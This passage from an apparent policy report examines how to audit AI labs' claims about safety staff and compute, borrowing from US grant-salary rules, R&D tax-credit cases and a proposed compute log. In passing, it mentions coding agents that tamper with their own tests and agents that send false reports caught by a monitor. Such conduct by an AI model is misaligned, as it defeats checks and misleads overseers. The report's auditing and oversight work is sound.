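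Outsiders' estimates of how many people work on safety at AI labs differ widely. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 15 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 620 in the whole field. Its count was based partly on the labs' research agendas and published output, and was meant to cover teams working full-time on technical safety. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a "rough estimate" of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

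| Count | Who counted | Whom they counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, December 2025: 20 to 30 | The lab | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | Survey answer |
| Z.ai, July 2026: "10+" | The lab | Its Safety Center | Survey answer |
| OpenAI, 2024: from about 30 to about 16 | A former employee | Staff working on AGI safety | Personal knowledge |
| OpenAI, 2025: 15 | An outsider | Technical safety researchers | Partly from research agendas and output |
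| Four labs, March 2026: about 373 | A columnist | "Safety-oriented roles" | Undisclosed |

The two outside figures for OpenAI, 15 and about 200, differ by a factor of about 13. Hiring between 2025 and March 2026 could explain some of the gap, but different definitions probably explain most of it. Mentat notes that the column's total doesn't define "safety role", and that alignment research, policy, and trust and safety (the policing of how people use a product) are different jobs. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 is close to the 15 in the growth analysis, which gives mild support to the count for the narrower category. The two may not be independent, though, because the later estimate could have drawn on press reports of the earlier one.

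None of these counts measures time, so even a complete published list of staff and their titles would not show how much safety research those people did.

### The federal rule on grant salaries

Universities, nonprofits and other recipients of US federal grants must base the salaries they charge to those grants on records that "accurately reflect the work performed" (*§ 200.430 Compensation—personal services*, Title 2 of the online Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR). A university can't charge half of a biologist's salary to a grant merely because she is named in her contract as the project's researcher.

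The records have to cover everything the employer pays the person to do, and the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. This helps catch double counting. Suppose a lab lists a researcher as full-time on safety in one document and as half-time on its next product in another. If it keeps one record of all her work, the two claims add up to 150 percent and somebody has to correct one of them. The shares are also based on total hours worked, so long hours don't inflate them. A person who works 60 hours a week and spends 24 on safety has a safety share of 40 percent, the same as a colleague who spends 16 hours out of 40.

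The rule also requires internal controls, which are checks and procedures that provide reasonable assurance that the charges are correct and properly allocated. The records must be part of the employer's official records, which makes it harder to produce a separate set for an audit.

The rule's treatment of budget estimates is the most useful part for AI labs, because a lab's staffing claims often start as plans. An estimate made before the work is not enough by itself to support a charge. An employer may use one for interim charges if its method produces reasonable approximations, it promptly records significant changes in the work, and it later reviews those charges and makes all necessary adjustments. It can ignore fluctuations lasting a month or two as long as the distribution is reasonable over the longer term.

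Suppose a lab plans in January for 25 people with safety titles to spend 60 percent of their time on safety research, or 15 FTEs. They do so until May, when the lab moves them onto a product launch, and they spend 30 percent of their time on safety research for the rest of the year. Their average for the year is 40 percent, or 10 FTEs. If the lab published the January figure as its safety staffing for the year, it would overstate the total by half, even if the planners acted in good faith. Under the federal rule, the lab would have to record the change and correct the figure.

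Some grants require the recipient to contribute its own resources, a practice called cost sharing. The rule requires the same records for salaries counted towards that contribution as for salaries the government pays. A lab that claims credit for putting staff on safety is in a similar position, even though it pays them with its own money rather than public money.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Salary costs are allowable only if they meet the rule's requirements, so a university with poor records may have to pay them itself. The government can also demand personnel activity reports, with signed certifications, showing how each employee's time was divided. A lab that makes a voluntary claim about its safety staff faces no comparable loss for poor records unless a regulator, contract or auditor imposes one.

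### Moore v. Commissioner

In one American tax case, a company knew that an employee had done research but had no record of how much. Nevco, which makes scoreboards for sports venues, claimed a federal research tax credit in 2014 and 2015. The claim included the salary and bonus of Gary Robert, Nevco's president and chief operating officer. Nevco's tax results passed to its sole owner, Gayla Moore, as Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2023) explains, so she and her husband Scott had to defend the claim. They said Robert had spent roughly 50 to 65 percent of his time on new product development, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim*.

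The US Tax Court ruled against them in February 2023. It found that the evidence did not establish what fraction of Robert's time was qualifying research. Nevco's payroll records showed how long employees worked but not what they worked on, and Robert could not even roughly estimate how much of his time had gone to research that met the legal definition. The court also found that he had not directly supervised or supported the company's director of engineering, whose salary the tax authority was willing to accept.

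The Moores appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, and lost in April 2024 (FindLaw, *Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*). The judges discussed only Robert's inability to estimate his qualifying time. They called the lack of written records a big problem but not the whole problem. The tax authority acknowledged that Robert had spent a lot of time on research, but the Moores had the burden of proof, so this didn't help them without a usable number.

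The Tax Adviser's *The research credit* concludes from the case that companies should document the employee time behind such claims. For an AI lab, the case matters most for senior staff. The head of safety may spend a week on hiring, a product launch, a regulator's questions and an alignment experiment, and a year later nobody will be able to work out how much time went to each. Counting the whole salary as safety research would repeat the Moores' mistake. An auditor could instead leave the executive out of the verified total and report the role separately, without implying that the executive did no safety research.

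The case also shows that time records can't support a claim if their categories are broader than the claim. "New product development" included work that might not have qualified for the credit, so even with a perfect record of Robert's hours on it, the court couldn't have determined how much of his time qualified. A lab will have the same problem if its staff record their time as "safety" but its published definition covers only alignment research.

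### From 25 titles to 10 full-time equivalents

The lab in the earlier example has 500 full-time employees, 25 of whom have safety titles. According to their time records, those 25 people spent 40 percent of their hours over the year on safety research, 30 percent on product moderation (keeping harmful requests and replies out of existing products), 20 percent on training product models and 10 percent on hiring, meetings and other overhead. Another 60 engineers have no safety title but spend 10 percent of their time on safety research.

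| What the lab counts | Calculation | FTEs | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a safety title | 25 × 100% | 25 | 5% |
| Safety research by titled staff | 25 × 40% | 10 | 2% |
| The same, plus their product moderation | 25 × 70% | 17.5 | 3.5% |
| Safety research by titled and untitled staff | 10 + (60 × 10%) | 16 | 3.2% |
| The same, plus titled staff's product moderation | 17.5 + 6 | 23.5 | 4.7% |

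The last figure is close to the original headcount of 25, but only by coincidence. It includes the equivalent of six people's time from engineers who aren't on the safety roster and more than seven from moderation, which a narrow definition would exclude. A headcount can therefore be close to a defensible total even when it is a poor description of the work.

The figure also depends on how the lab treats overhead. If the lab divides the 25 people's overhead in proportion to their other work, safety research accounts for 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points of their time, and the 10 FTEs become about 11. Either method is acceptable, but a lab that changes methods from one year to the next can report growth that didn't happen.

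Engineers who do safety research without a safety title are easier to miss than moderation work done under one, because the lab may never have asked them for time records. *Information for Prospective New Awardees*, guidance from the US National Science Foundation, requires time-and-effort reports only from employees who work on federally funded projects. That makes sense when the main worry is that a grantee will overcharge. If an AI lab collected reports only from people with safety titles, it could correct an inflated headcount but would miss safety research done by other staff.

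Staff should therefore record the project they worked on and let someone else classify it. An auditor who sees 400 hours recorded for a named moderation project can include or exclude them, depending on the definition of safety research being used. If those hours have already been added to a total labelled "safety", the auditor can only separate them by asking the staff again, and by then the staff, like Robert, may not remember accurately.

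### Burden and habit

Researchers dislike timesheets, and a lab has good reason not to make 500 people account for every quarter of an hour. The federal rule accepts percentages and doesn't generally require a daily count of hours for salaried staff. It describes teaching, research and administration at universities as often "inextricably intermingled" and does not require a precise assessment of each. Management Concepts, a training company, notes that the current federal guidance dropped the term "time and effort reporting". Organisations with strong internal controls may not need traditional activity reports, although they still have to document the salaries they charge.

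Sampling would reduce the work further. With approval, state and local governments and Indian tribes may use random moment sampling, in which an employer asks staff at randomly chosen moments what they are doing. The sample generally has to include every employee whose pay the results will allocate, and it must cover the whole period. If the example lab asked its 25 titled staff 400 such questions over the year, each person would answer 16. A result of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 10 FTEs could plausibly be about 9 to 11, which is precise enough to reject a claim of 25.

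Finding staff who do safety research without a safety title takes a larger sample. Asking each of the lab's 500 employees four questions a year would produce 2,000 answers. If 3.2 percent of the answers were about safety research, the estimate would be 16 full-time equivalents, with a plausible range of roughly 12 to 20. This is less precise than surveying only the safety team, but it takes each employee only a few minutes a year and catches work that the narrower survey would miss.

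Repeating the same estimate out of habit is a harder problem than the burden of filling in timesheets. A researcher who enters 60 percent for safety in January may enter the same number every week until December, even if she spends eight of those months mostly on a product launch. Her manager may approve it without checking. Certification doesn't fix this, because a signature adds little to a careless estimate if the signer has no better information.

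An auditor can look for signs that staff are copying old time entries. Real work varies, so percentages that stay the same through a reorganisation or a major release are a reason to ask questions. The auditor can also compare a few weeks of entries with code changes, meeting calendars and the computing jobs those staff ran. In the example, if activity on safety projects fell in May while the time records stayed at 60 percent, that would suggest copying. Asking staff at random moments what they are working on reduces this problem, but an employee who knows which answer the company prefers can still give it. The best protection is probably to ask for the project's name rather than whether the work is safety research, because a colleague can contradict a false project name.

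### Staff time when AI agents do the research

Staff time becomes a poorer measure of research effort as AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, take on more of the work. At Anthropic, for example, the company's model Claude leads part of the research. Two researchers may each spend 40 percent of their time on safety, one running a few experiments by hand and the other directing fifty agents, and time records would show 0.4 FTE for each.

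An auditor can't tell from a payroll whether staff time overstates or understates safety research's share of the computing used by the example lab's research agents. Suppose safety research takes 2 percent of staff time. That figure would be four times its share of the agents' GPU-hours if that share were 0.5 percent, but only a fifth of it if the safety staff directed 10 percent of the GPU-hours.

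It is also unclear how to record an hour spent directing agents on several projects at once. In the federal sampling system, an employer may allocate a supervisor's pay according to the sampled work of their staff. By analogy, a researcher whose agents used 30 percent of their GPU-hours on safety projects would have 30 percent of her time counted as safety research. But GPU-hours are a poor measure of her attention, because she might spend most of the day on one small safety experiment that keeps failing while a large capabilities job runs by itself.

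Staff time is still worth recording in such a lab because people have to decide what the agents should study and whether to believe their results. If 10 FTEs once checked their own experiments and now check ten times as much work by agents, each piece of work gets about a tenth of the human attention, even though the headcount is the same. An auditor would therefore want records of both staff hours and agents' GPU-hours for each project, with the same project names in both.

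## Project charters: lessons from the US research tax credit

An auditor who knows how much staff time and computing went into a project still has to decide whether the project was safety research. If the lab defines safety research by intent, the best written evidence is usually the project's approval paperwork, provided it predates the work. US tax examiners use the same kind of paperwork to check whether work that a company calls research qualifies for a tax credit, and much of their method would also work for auditing an AI lab.

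### What approval documents contain

A good charter states a project's aim, owner, budget and expected use. It also sets measures of success, such as a target test score, and lists results that would lead the lab to stop the project. In a budget request, the team asks for people, money and GPU-hours and argues that its project deserves them more than others do. The approval memo records who agreed to the request, when, and on what conditions. At a small lab, all of this may fit on one page or in a message thread.

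Like other records made at the time, these documents are hard to tailor to a later claim. Managers also rely on them to allocate chips, and an author who misdescribes a project may have to explain the discrepancy at the next review. Managers have not relied in this way on an account that a lab writes a year later for a blog post or an auditor.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, takes a similar view. Its *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) tells examiners to base their work on records that the company made at the time. It suggests asking for project authorisations, budgets, work orders, progress reports, submissions to management and meeting minutes. It also suggests asking for the company's internal policy on approving projects, which is easy to overlook but can show an examiner what a researcher had to write to get funding.

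One serious weakness of approval documents is that the people writing them know which label wins approval. Suppose a lab reserves a tenth of its research chips for safety, and some of those chips are free while everyone else waits six weeks. A researcher who wants to train a better product model then has a good reason to describe the project as safety research. The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI's leaders reportedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, and a team in that position might emphasize the commercial value of work it was doing for safety.

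An auditor needs to know which pool of chips had spare capacity when the team applied for computing time. Approval rates and waiting times for each label would show this. The auditor can also look for a proposal that managers rejected under one label and approved under another. If the stated aim changed between the two drafts but the planned experiments didn't, the new label probably reflects the approval process more than the research.

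### The four-part test

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit for research spending above a base amount, so they have a financial reason to classify their work as research. According to Accounting Today's *How to think about preparation of R&D tax credit documentation*, about 105,000 filers claimed the credit in 2021, and it is the largest domestic audit issue for the IRS division that handles large businesses.

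The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), which cover the form for claiming the credit, set out a test with four requirements, all of which a project has to meet.

| Requirement | What the company has to show | Nearest question about a safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Research expense | It spent the money to resolve uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product | What did the team not know at the start? |
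| Technological information | It was looking for information that is technological in nature | None, since nearly all of a lab's technical work would pass |
| Business component | It intended to use the results in a new or improved product or process | What did the lab expect to do with the results? |
| Process of experimentation | Substantially all of the research activities were part of evaluating alternatives | How much of the work served the safety aim? |

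An experiment that fails can still qualify for the tax credit, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* defines uncertainty by what the company knew when it began the project. A safety label should work the same way, because otherwise a lab could count only the projects that happened to reduce some harm.

A company has to apply the test separately to each business component (a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention), so it can't qualify a whole research department at once. In its *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008), the IRS warns examiners about claims that multiply a department's wages by a percentage that a manager remembers, because the examiner can't connect those wages to any project. In one case the guide describes, a company with 450 employees listed the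 salaries of the 227 its tax manager thought qualified, and the Tax Court refused to work out a reasonable share for it. An AI lab that records its GPU-hours by team instead of by project would have the same problem.

"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent. In the regulation's example, a carmaker lowers a car's hood to save fuel and has to redesign the air intake and cooling systems to match. Designing and testing alternatives makes up 85 percent of the work, so the project passes. The other 15 percent also qualifies if it meets the rule on research expenses and falls under none of the law's exclusions, such as market research or routine quality checks.

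A project that falls below 80 percent may still qualify in part. Under the regulation's shrinking-back rule, the company applies the test to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts, until one passes or the most basic part fails. For example, a motorcycle engine might fail as a whole while its new carburettor passes. The rule is useful for mixed projects, but the company needs separate records for the carburettor.

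The IRS is also asking for more detail by project. For tax years beginning after 2025, most companies that claim the credit must complete Section G of Form 6765, though some smaller ones are exempt. They list their projects from largest to smallest until they have covered 80 percent of their research expenses or reached 50 projects, then combine the rest in one line. For each project, they report spending on wages, supplies, rented computers and contract research, under a name or code that matches their own books.

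A lab could give its auditor a similar list of the projects that make up 80 percent of the GPU-hours it labels as safety research, and report the rest as one total. The auditor would still need to sample the rest, because the lab could include many small projects there that may not be safety research.

### Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner

Little Sandy Coal is the parent of a shipyard in southern Indiana. For the tax year ending in June 2014, it claimed the credit for designing and building 11 vessels of kinds the shipyard had never built. The IRS disallowed the claim, the Tax Court agreed, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in March 2023. Judge Brennan, writing for the appeals court, concluded that the company "claimed more tax credit than it could prove" (*Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, 2023).

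The two sides agreed to treat a tanker barge and a dry dock as representative of all 11 vessels. For the tanker, the company claimed about $2.5 million in production wages and $3.9 million in supplies. For the dry dock, it claimed about $146,000 in production wages and $1.9 million in supplies. It also claimed $609,276 in wages for engineers, managers and draftsmen across the 11 vessels, without dividing that sum by vessel.

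The company had no records connecting these people's work to experiments. One witness testified that 60 percent was a reasonable estimate of the lead engineer's time on design and development. But the engineer also managed payrolls, dealt with clients, prepared bids and handled supplies, and the evidence didn't show how much of his time was research. The judges had the same difficulty with the managers. Brennan wrote that the law requires courts to rely on evidence rather than take such claims on faith.

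The company did have time records for the production workers. A technician analysed them and estimated that 87 percent of the hours spent building the tanker went to items that differed from those on the shipyard's previous tanker. That figure is above 80 percent, but it measures how much of the ship was new. The legal test is how much of the work was experimentation, which is a different measure since a welder may do ordinary welding on a newly designed part.

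The Tax Court had generously assumed that all $609,276 in wages went to experiments on the tanker. It divided that amount by the sum of those wages and the tanker's production wages, and got 19.6 percent. The result was so low partly because the court had refused to count any production work as experimentation. The Seventh Circuit thought this refusal was a mistake, since building a prototype can be part of an experiment if the company uses it to compare alternatives. The company still lost because it hadn't documented which hypotheses or alternatives it had tested. It had measured the finished tanker's cargo capacity, but the judges regarded that as closer to checking that the customer was getting what it had ordered.

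Some of the work might well have qualified. The shipyard had redesigned the notch where the tanker connects to a tug, and one of the dry dock's plates went through five revisions. But the company had claimed whole vessels and kept no separate records for their parts, so the judges could not apply the shrinking-back rule. Brennan advised other companies to document their research on individual parts in case the whole doesn't qualify.

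A lab could easily make the shipyard's mistakes. The statement "Most of this project concerned a new monitoring method" describes the project's subject, much like the 87 percent, and gives little indication of how the team used its GPU-hours. A lab that labels a whole project as safety research without recording its parts may also lose credit for the parts that qualified.

### When later accounts conflict with older records

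A more recent case, *George v. Commissioner* (2026), shows what happens when a company has good records for some projects and not for others. Judge Greaves's opinion concerned a large poultry producer that hadn't claimed the research credit on its original returns for 2012 to 2014. The company then hired a consulting firm, which began a study in 2014 and identified many research trials of feed additives, vaccines and breeds. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First* goes through the court's findings trial by trial.

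The company said it had tested higher doses of the additive salinomycin in one trial, but its feed recipes from the time showed the standard dose, and the court disallowed the claim. The company's claim for a new genetic line of chickens, which it had compared with a control group using slaughter data, was much more successful. A trial of a drug combination qualified for 2012 but not for 2013, because the successful results in 2012 had resolved the uncertainty. The court allowed research expenses totaling $5.1 million for 2012, almost $7.3 million for 2013 and over $1.9 million for 2014, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026).

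The feed recipes were persuasive because the company wrote them to mix feed, not to support a tax claim. An AI lab's equivalent is the configuration file for a training run, which lists the data, the settings and the score the run is meant to improve. If a charter describes a project as reducing deception but the configuration files contain only coding tasks and a programming score, the auditor should rely on the files. The drug trial shows that a project can qualify one year and not the next, so the auditor should recheck long projects every year.

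### A reward model chartered as safety research

The same method works on an invented AI project. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores in training to make highly scored answers more common. In January, a lab approves a project to train a reward model that gives low scores when a chatbot agrees with a user's false statement. The lab has already defined safety research as work whose main aim is to reduce a named harm from AI systems.

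The charter gives the project to the alignment team, with a budget of 300,000 GPU-hours over two quarters. The team expects to publish its method and has no plan to use the reward model in a product. The charter's targets are to reduce the share of false statements that the chatbot accepts from 24 percent to below 10 percent and to keep the chatbot's scores on general ability tests within one point of where they were. By December, the lab has released a chatbot trained with the reward model, and the auditor has to decide whether the project was safety research.

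The auditor starts with any amendments to the charter. Suppose that in April a manager added 200,000 GPU-hours "to improve overall answer quality". Under the tax regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, whether a company developed software for its own internal use depends on its intent at the beginning. If the company later improves the software for a different purpose, the improvements are treated separately. By analogy, the original 300,000 GPU-hours can keep the safety label, while the auditor judges the other 200,000 by the April amendment. The auditor should be more suspicious of an amendment that changes the wording of the aim but not the budget or experiments, especially if the lab was about to publish a safety figure.

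Success measures are harder to misrepresent than aims because a team has to report results against them. They are most informative when two goals conflict. Suppose the team compares two versions of the reward model. The strict version cuts the chatbot's acceptance of false statements to 8 percent, but human raters like its answers slightly less than the current product's. The popular version cuts acceptance only to 15 percent, but raters prefer its answers to the current product's 56 percent of the time. If the lab chooses the popular version, it has missed its own safety target in order to please users. An auditor would learn more about the lab's intent from the notes of the meeting where it made that choice than from the charter's opening paragraph.

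Code reuse is weaker evidence. The lab's version history will show which files other teams copied and when, but engineers often copy useful code, and a product team that borrows a data-loading script hasn't changed the original project's purpose. The timing of a product team's request matters more. If the team asked for the reward model in December, a month before the charter described it as having no product use, the charter was misleading from the start.

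The release doesn't disqualify the work as safety research either, at least under this lab's definition, because a method for making chatbots more honest does little good if no chatbot uses it. But the release contradicts the expected use in the charter, so the auditor should find out when and why the plan changed. Work after that point may need a different label. US tax law excludes research done once a product is ready for commercial sale or use, and a lab could similarly stop counting GPU-hours as safety research once the product team adopts the reward model and starts retuning it for each release. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, which is based on effects, the compute would count as capabilities compute if the chatbot's abilities improved at all, regardless of the charter.

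These records could lead the auditor to three different results.

| What the records show | Treatment | GPU-hours counted as safety research |
|---|---|---|
| No April amendment; the lab chose the strict version and released it to reduce false agreement | The label survives | 300,000 |
| The April amendment added 200,000 GPU-hours for answer quality, and the lab logged those jobs separately | Split the project | 300,000 of 500,000 |
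| From the start, raters gave each answer a single score for honesty and helpfulness together, and every run used it | No defensible split | Anywhere from 0 to 500,000 |

In the case with the amendment, 60 percent of the GPU-hours served the safety aim, so the project as a whole would fail an 80 percent test. Under the shrinking-back rule, the auditor can then test the original part alone, and it passes. This depends on the compute log distinguishing the two sets of jobs. If it doesn't, the lab, like the shipyard, can't show that any part of the project qualifies.

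The 80 percent threshold works poorly for calculating a lab's total, though. If 400,000 of the 500,000 GPU-hours had served the safety aim, the project would have passed, and a lab following the tax rule could have counted all 500,000, a quarter more than the real figure. An auditor could reasonably use the threshold to decide whether a project's label is fair, but for the total it is better to count the actual hours wherever the log can separate them.

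Where raters gave a single score for honesty and helpfulness, the log can't be used to divide the hours between them, because every job served both aims. If 30 percent of the training examples involved false statements, the lab could count 30 percent of the hours as honesty work. It could also ask the manager, who might remember 70 percent of the effort going to honesty. Nothing in the records favours either number, and the lab will probably choose the higher one if it has to pick.

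Tax law sets a fixed percentage for software that serves both a company's internal administration and outside users, because it treats the two uses differently. The company first separates any part that serves only outsiders. It may then count 25 percent of its qualified research spending on the rest toward the credit, if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use. The 25 percent is a convention rather than a measurement, but it is predictable and a company can't inflate it.

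A lab would do better to report inseparable projects on a separate line than to adopt a convention like this. Nobody has the authority to set one for the industry, and a lab that set its own could pick a generous figure. Suppose the lab used 10 million GPU-hours for R&D that year, including 400,000 on undisputed safety research. Its safety share would be 4 percent without the reward model, 5.25 percent with a quarter of it, and 9 percent with all of it. Readers could do this arithmetic themselves if the project had its own line.

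### Gan's model of fixed safety shares

How much these mixed projects matter depends on how the figures are used. One proposed use is to require labs to devote a fixed share of compute to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of such a rule, and the model's results change considerably if safety work also advances capabilities.

In the model, a lab starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. If nothing changes, the probability of catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent. Gan assumes both this number and how risk rises with capability. A regulator can move compute into safety research, but only within limits on how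 much service customers lose and how long any advance in capability is delayed.

The regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is less productive than expected and others where its results don't carry over fully to stronger models. For each one, he compares the catastrophe probability under the regulator's choice with the lowest probability the regulator could have reached if it had known the facts in advance. Economists call the difference regret.

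In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the regret never exceeds 0.28 percentage points. So in this model the regulator can set a fixed share without knowing much about how safety research works. The other three possibilities include what Gan calls spillover, where each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research. The worst regret then rises to between about 5 and 8 points, depending on how much service customers may lose and what happens to the lab's compute afterwards.

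In one version of the model, the regulator sets safety's share at 14.5 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.1 percent without spillover or 58.7 percent with it. The spillover itself adds only 0.6 points to the risk. Most of the 5.4-point regret arises because a regulator who had known about the spillover would have required more safety research. When safety compute also speeds up capabilities research, customers get better models sooner and lose less service overall, so the regulator can move more compute to safety before reaching the limit.

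Gan finds that in the version with the 14.5 percent share, knowing whether there is spillover would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is productive would not reduce it at all. Knowing about spillover helps less in a case where safety research is also weak and carries over poorly to stronger models. The regret there is only about 0.2 points, because extra safety compute wouldn't have achieved much anyway.

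This gives an auditor a reason to check whether a project also advanced capabilities, even if it deserves the safety label. A regulator who sees only "500,000 GPU-hours of safety research" can't tell whether the reward model also improved the product. At Gan's rate of spillover, that project would have advanced capabilities as much as 100,000 GPU-hours of capabilities research. A lab could estimate the actual spillover by training the same chatbot with and without the reward model and comparing the two versions' scores on ability tests.

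The sizes of these effects depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model includes only one regulated lab, and its regulator learns about spillover perfectly and at no cost. An auditor working from charters, amendments and code histories would have to spend money to get a less certain answer.

### What tax law has and safety research lacks

Congress defined qualifying research for the tax credit with four requirements, the Treasury added the 80 percent rule and worked examples, and courts settle disputes. Even so, the Tax Court and the Seventh Circuit disagreed about whether building a prototype could count as experimentation. Safety research has no legal definition, so an auditor using the tax method can decide whether the reward model fits the lab's definition, but not whether that definition is a good one.

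An auditor could not use the tax credit's four-part test to identify safety research. The test is whether a company was experimenting to improve a product, and most capabilities research would pass as easily as most safety research. A reward model, for example, would probably qualify whether the lab built it to make a chatbot more honest or more popular.

A lab has less to lose from poor records than a company that claims a tax credit. An auditor can partly make up for this by agreeing with the lab beforehand on which records it will keep. The IRS guide describes such agreements with large companies. If the company keeps the agreed records, the IRS will generally not reject its claim for lack of evidence, though it can still dispute whether the work was research.

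If a lab claims the credit, the auditor can also use Section G of its Form 6765. The people who prepare the form want to show that the company did research, and they have no particular reason to care whether a project sounds like safety. If the form lists a project as part of the company's main chatbot but the safety report lists it as independent alignment research, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy. The form will miss some projects because it leaves out research done abroad and combines smaller projects. It is also a poor guide to compute, because the IRS doesn't let a company count rented computers if it is their primary user, which may exclude many of the clusters that labs rent.

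## Compute logs: the AI Futures Project's disclosure proposal

An auditor can learn from a charter what a lab meant a project to do, but needs a compute log to find out how much computing the project used. Large clusters already keep some form of log, because the software that assigns jobs to chips has to track who is using them and when they will be free. Engineers use these logs to share chips and fix faults, but the logs may be too patchy to support a percentage in a public report.

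In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed a log that could support such an audit. Lifland made the general case for verified compute allocation disclosures, and a week later Dean and Larsen set out the steps. A lab would log every workload, convert the chips used to a common unit, classify the work, estimate how much capacity was idle and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the published result.

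The group mainly wants to slow AI development, so it needs a way to tell whether a lab has slowed down. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. A lab under such a cap would gain by describing its capabilities research as something else, so they propose a strict rule about what it may leave out of the capabilities total. The rule also helps an auditor check a safety label, but it can give odd results when used this way.

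### What goes into the log

Dean and Larsen want each lab to record all its compute, measured in GPU-hours, in one database. Every entry gives the chip type and the time the work ran. The other details depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | Who answers for it | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | Code and datasets; links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
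| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model; amount of text processed; whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal access key | The same, with links to any R&D jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model; amount of text processed; links to the workloads it monitors |

The log would also hold transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except where a customer's contract forbids the lab to keep them.

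The log includes these links because AI agents now launch many jobs themselves. If an agent starts an experiment that starts forty more, the auditor can follow the links back to the person who set the agent to work. A log also shows which jobs ran, whereas budgets such as OpenAI's quarterly ones show only how much compute a team could have used.

Dean and Larsen include a few sample entries. In one, a job owned by mchen used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9. To add this job to others, the lab has to convert its hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. Epoch AI compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s by that measure, so the job used about 243,000 H100-hours. The same 96,000 hours on Amazon's Trainium2 chips would equal only about 63,000 H100-hours.

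The conversion between chip types matters for a safety label whenever safety researchers use different chips from everyone else. Performance on paper is only one possible basis for the conversion, and it may overstate how much a newer chip helps a job that spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their conversion ratios with each disclosure so that readers can redo the calculation with other ratios.

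The lab also has to decide which hours belong to a project. The first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count all the compute a project uses. Under that rule, failed runs count as well as successful ones. Whatever rule the lab chooses, it has to apply it to every project. If it counts debugging as part of the project in safety research but as general overhead in capabilities research, safety's share will look larger than it is.

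### One entry, traced to its owner, charter and output

The job that mchen ran looks like ordinary training, which few people would call safety research. Another sample entry, owned by rlopez, is harder to classify. It lists a file named evals.py and a dataset named rl-envs-v2. The file name suggests an evaluation, a test of how a model behaves. The dataset name suggests reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks that labs often use to train models. The job could be a safety test, a test of ability, or a step towards training a better product.

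Suppose the lab has labelled the job safety research. The auditor first looks up the job's owner, rlopez. Staff records show that rlopez belongs to a team studying how coding agents cheat, and the team's time records for those two weeks list a project on agents that tamper with their own tests. This supports the label, but rlopez may work on several projects, and nothing yet connects the job to this one.

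The proposal is weak at connecting log entries to projects. An R&D entry has an owner, code and data, but Dean and Larsen's list of fields doesn't include a project name or charter number. An auditor would have to infer the project from the owner, which is easy for a researcher with one project but unreliable for a manager with ten. A lab could fix this with little effort by requiring a project code before any job starts and using the same code in its charters and time records.

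The auditor uses that project code to find the charter, which describes a plan to measure how often a new model edits the tests that its code is supposed to pass. The budget is 20,000 GPU-hours and the planned output is a report. The auditor then adds up the GPU-hours in every log entry with the same project code. A total of 19,000 would fit the charter. If the total is 60,000, either the project has grown without a new approval or somebody is logging other work under its project code, and the auditor should read the largest entries first.

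The auditor would next read the version of evals.py that ran that day to see whether it only scored the model's answers or also saved them, with their scores, in a form suitable for training. Saving them is not suspicious in itself, since researchers keep data in case they want to check a result.

The auditor still has to find out where the output went. The log links a job only to the jobs it started, so the links won't show that someone else used its results a month later. But every R&D entry lists its datasets, so the auditor can search later entries for the file that rlopez's job produced. If the only later use was a script that drew charts for the report, the job keeps its label. If a training run for the next product read the file, the output helped to make a more capable model, and Dean and Larsen's rule would put the work under capabilities whatever the charter said. The search is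 more reliable if the log identifies files by a fingerprint computed from their contents, because people often rename files.

The auditor would need to do the same search for monitors. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, entries for customer and internal use of models record whether the text feeds into training, but entries for monitoring don't. For example, the hypothetical verifier first flagged an agent's false reports and later helped to train the agent. Its log entries could look the same in both periods, so the auditor would discover the change only from the entries of the training jobs that used its judgments.

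### Any capability gain counts

Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems and people classify the logged work together. Under their rule, work that has any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities compute. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally for any of these purposes.

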